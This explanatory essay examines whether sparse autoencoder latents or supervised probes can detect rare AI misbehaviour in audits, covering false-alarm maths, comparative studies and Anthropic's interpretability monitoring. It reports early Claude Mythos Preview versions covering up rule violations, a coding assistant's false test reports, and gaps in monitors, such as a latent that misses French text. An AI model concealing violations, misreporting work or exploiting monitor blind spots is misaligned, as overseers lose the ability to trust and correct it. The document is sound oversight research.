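An auditor who has found a latent for a rare behaviour may want to use it to flag that behaviour. Such behaviour can be very rare. In Anthropic's internal tests of Claude Mythos Preview, early versions of the model sometimes broke a rule and then tried to cover it up. This happened in fewer than one interaction in 100,000, according to Ken Huang's newsletter *Agentic AI*.

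Take a behaviour that occurs in exactly one interaction in 100,000. Suppose that the latent fires in 90% of those interactions and, by mistake, in one in 10,000 of the others. Ten million interactions would contain 100 cases of the behaviour. The latent would catch 90 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision would be

$$\frac{90}{90 + 1{,}000} \approx 8\%$$

Catching all 100 cases would raise the precision only to 9%, whereas cutting false positives tenfold would raise it to 47%. For rare behaviour, lowering the false-positive rate usually helps much more than raising recall.

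A precision of 8% may be good enough if people review the alarms. They would read 1,090 interactions to find 90 cases, compared with about nine million under random sampling. The same precision would be far too low for a system that automatically blocked every flagged interaction, because about eleven out of twelve blocks would be mistakes.

Even an AUROC of 0.999 doesn't guarantee that a detector is selective enough. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a detector with that score that catches 90% of cases of the behaviour also flags about one in 1,000 examples without it. If the behaviour occurs in one in 100,000 examples, the detector's precision would be under 1%.

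### Supervised probes against latents

An auditor who can label examples of a behaviour can train a probe on the model's activations without using an SAE. On the 4,096 most common *SynthSAEBench* features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's probes had an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE.

Part of that gap may come from the choice of thresholds. The researchers tuned each probe's threshold on labelled data but counted a latent as firing whenever its activation was above zero. A latent with a tuned threshold might make fewer mistakes.

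Tests on real models also favour probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and took the activations at the last token. To build an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this probe with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the original activations.

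To imitate the choice a practitioner would face, they selected the method that did best on validation data for each task and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They did this first with only the ordinary methods available, then with SAE probes added. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, they selected SAE probes on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test AUROC fell slightly when SAE probes were available.

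Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help when good data was scarce, because a dictionary of ready-made concepts might make up for having few examples of a rare phenomenon. They cut the training sets to between 2 and 1,024 examples and, in other runs, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes produced no meaningful average gain at any setting.

The runs with little data are more relevant to rare behaviour than the runs with unequal classes. A 5% share of positives is still 5,000 times the rate in the alarm example, and AUROC doesn't depend on how common positives are, so the runs with unequal classes don't show how many false alarms a probe would raise in use. These tests also compare averages over many tasks, so an SAE with a clean latent for one rare behaviour could still be very useful for detecting it.

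In the study, a latent for mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French. It didn't fire on the French phrase for "living room" at all. An auditor who had tested this latent only in English and then used it to monitor French text would wrongly conclude that the text never mentions living rooms.

Several results that first favoured SAEs disappeared when Kantamneni and colleagues improved the comparison. Using each latent's highest activation across the text raised the share of tasks that SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but that share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes also had a good way to use all the tokens.

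### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

In a task closer to an audit, reported in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to try to detect prompts in which the user asks for something harmful. Their hardest test set came from different sources than the training data and included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It also contained harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction.

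A linear probe trained on 4,046 examples had an AUROC of about 0.999 on this unfamiliar data. Single latents did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could fit it and did well on similar prompts, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The test set's 3,850 examples are too few to judge the probe as an alarm for very rare behaviour. Even if every example were harmless and the probe flagged none, its false-positive rate could still be as high as one in 1,300 (at 95% confidence), far above the one in 10,000 assumed earlier.

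Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered performance by only about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt. On the unfamiliar ones, the drop was 0.048 for the original SAE and 0.039 for the one with further training. Some information about harmful intent was therefore in the model's activations but missing from the reconstructions, so no search through the latents could have recovered it.

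Failing to find a "harmful intent" latent doesn't prove that the SAE missed a single feature for it. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may be a loose combination of many concepts, which a linear probe can add up even if the model has no separate direction for harmful intent. The SAE may also have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them, or its latents may have represented misleading patterns in the training data just as well as the real signs of harm. Smith and colleagues guess that several of these explanations are partly right.

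### Where would the labels come from?

The probe for harmful intent was trained on thousands of labelled prompts. A probe for false test reports would need examples of false reports, ordinary text and true reports that closely resemble the false ones. Without the true reports, it could learn to detect any mention of test results. The examples should also come from the assistant's normal work, or something close to it, so that the probe doesn't learn to detect an artificial set-up.

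Labelled examples quickly become scarce as behaviour gets rarer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 80% of two million sampled activations to train and tune their probes. If the generator stretches its frequency curve as assumed earlier, the rarest feature they probed fires about once in 270 inputs, which gives more than 5,000 positive examples. In the same 80%, a feature that fires once in 100,000 inputs would have about 16, and one that fires once in 100 million would probably have none.

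A program could find the coding assistant's false reports by comparing each message with the test log, so a probe would be useful mainly where the log is missing. For behaviour that leaves no such record, the auditor could prompt or train a model to misbehave, but the probe might then learn to recognise the prompting, or a kind of deliberate misbehaviour that differs from what happens in normal use. If she doesn't know what behaviour to look for, she can't label examples to train a probe.

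SAE probes like those tested above also have this problem, because the researchers needed labels to choose the latents. An SAE is more useful earlier, while the auditor is still exploring. Suppose she notices a latent that seems to fire on cover-ups and has the error rates in the alarm example. Reading the 1,090 flagged interactions would give her 90 confirmed cases and 1,000 negatives on which the latent also fired, and she could then train a probe on them.

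The new probe might miss the same kinds of cases as the latent. The flagged interactions don't include the 10 cases that the latent missed, and if those are all of one kind, such as cover-ups in French, the probe's training data would contain no examples of that kind. Random sampling or a second search method would be a sensible precaution.

### Should auditors rely on SAEs at all?

Smith and colleagues made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find important tasks on which they beat simpler methods. Most of the SAE successes in fair comparisons were on niche tasks, such as getting a model to avoid regular expressions (a notation for text patterns). *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by the same team as the 113-task study, similarly reports "not yet much evidence" that SAEs are useful in their current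 form.

Both groups still see some value in SAEs. Smith and colleagues found them helpful for spotting flaws in data. A latent for question marks revealed that only the harmless half of their training set contained questions, which a probe could have used as a shortcut. They fixed this flaw before comparing the methods. The fix also helped the linear probe, so the scores leave out part of what the SAE contributed. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find similar flaws, but later showed that ordinary probes could expose them too.

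Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend SAEs in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They point out that the main negative results come from tasks where the researcher names a concept in advance and uses the SAE to detect, strengthen or remove it. In the successful applications, researchers use the SAE to find concepts they had not named. In one project, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, selected the latents that predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the methods they compared it with.

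Another project used a closely related method to study how a language model writes rhyming couplets. A latent for "rabbit" was active once the model had finished the first line, although the word came only at the end of the second. This suggested that the model plans the rhyme before it writes the second line, and interventions confirmed it. Researchers would not have known to train a probe for "rabbit" at that position.

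Peng, Movva and colleagues add that unreliable latents are acceptable for discovery. Once a latent has suggested a concept, the researcher can label the data for that concept directly and no longer needs the latent. The labeling also exposes bad suggestions. But in monitoring, every missed case or false alarm does harm.

That argument is convincing for suggestions the SAE makes, but the check can't reveal a concept that no latent suggested. Someone studying headlines can accept that loss because the other hypotheses are still useful, but an auditor may care most about the behaviour the SAE missed. The headline concepts were also presumably common enough to show a statistical relationship with engagement, so the project provides little evidence about rare ones. In *AuditBench*, where the investigator had to discover planted behaviours, an SAE added little to ordinary chat. An SAE therefore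 isn't necessarily the best tool, even when the concept isn't known in advance.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the problem to current SAE designs and training. Their probes show that the activations contain the information needed to detect common features, so the SAEs do not fully use it. The full-width tests support this view, since better training recipes nearly quadrupled Rare F1 for one design.

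However, better training can't supply missing examples. The benchmark also doesn't show that a concept such as harmful intent has its own direction in a real model that a better SAE could find. Smith and colleagues say that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to tell apart from fixable ones.

An auditor can combine these views by exploring with an SAE, monitoring with a supervised probe whenever she can get labels, and adopting better SAEs as they appear. None of the three arguments supports treating a missing latent as evidence that a rare feature is absent.

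### What do laboratories claim from latents?

Anthropic has used SAEs in its pre-release audits. It listed SAE latents among the methods it "experimented with" for investigating the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6 in that model's February 2026 system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, published two months later, has a separate section for analyses of the model's internals, including large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

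*White-Box Interpretability*, a secondary summary of the Mythos card, reports that Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and that its latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". It adds that Anthropic found the latents that mattered for a particular action by using gradients to estimate how strongly each one affected the model's output. Another summary, *Section 4b*, reports that for the large-scale monitoring Anthropic selected latents for concepts chosen in advance, including deception and reward hacking.

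The best-known claims are about latents that did fire. When early versions of Mythos Preview covered up a rule violation, latents associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during the relevant reasoning. This is useful evidence about an action Anthropic had already observed, even if the dictionary is incomplete, as long as the latents are selective. If the concealment latent also fired whenever the model wrote ordinary code to hide a password, its activity during a cover-up would be much weaker evidence.

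An auditor who wanted to use the same latents for reassurance would also need to know how often they fire on deceptive transcripts. Suppose a deception latent doesn't fire in any of a million transcripts. If it would fire in 90% of deceptive transcripts, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in a million are deceptive. If a rare form of deception activates the latent only 1% of the time, perhaps because a more specific latent has absorbed that form, the same result is compatible with 300 such transcripts in a million.
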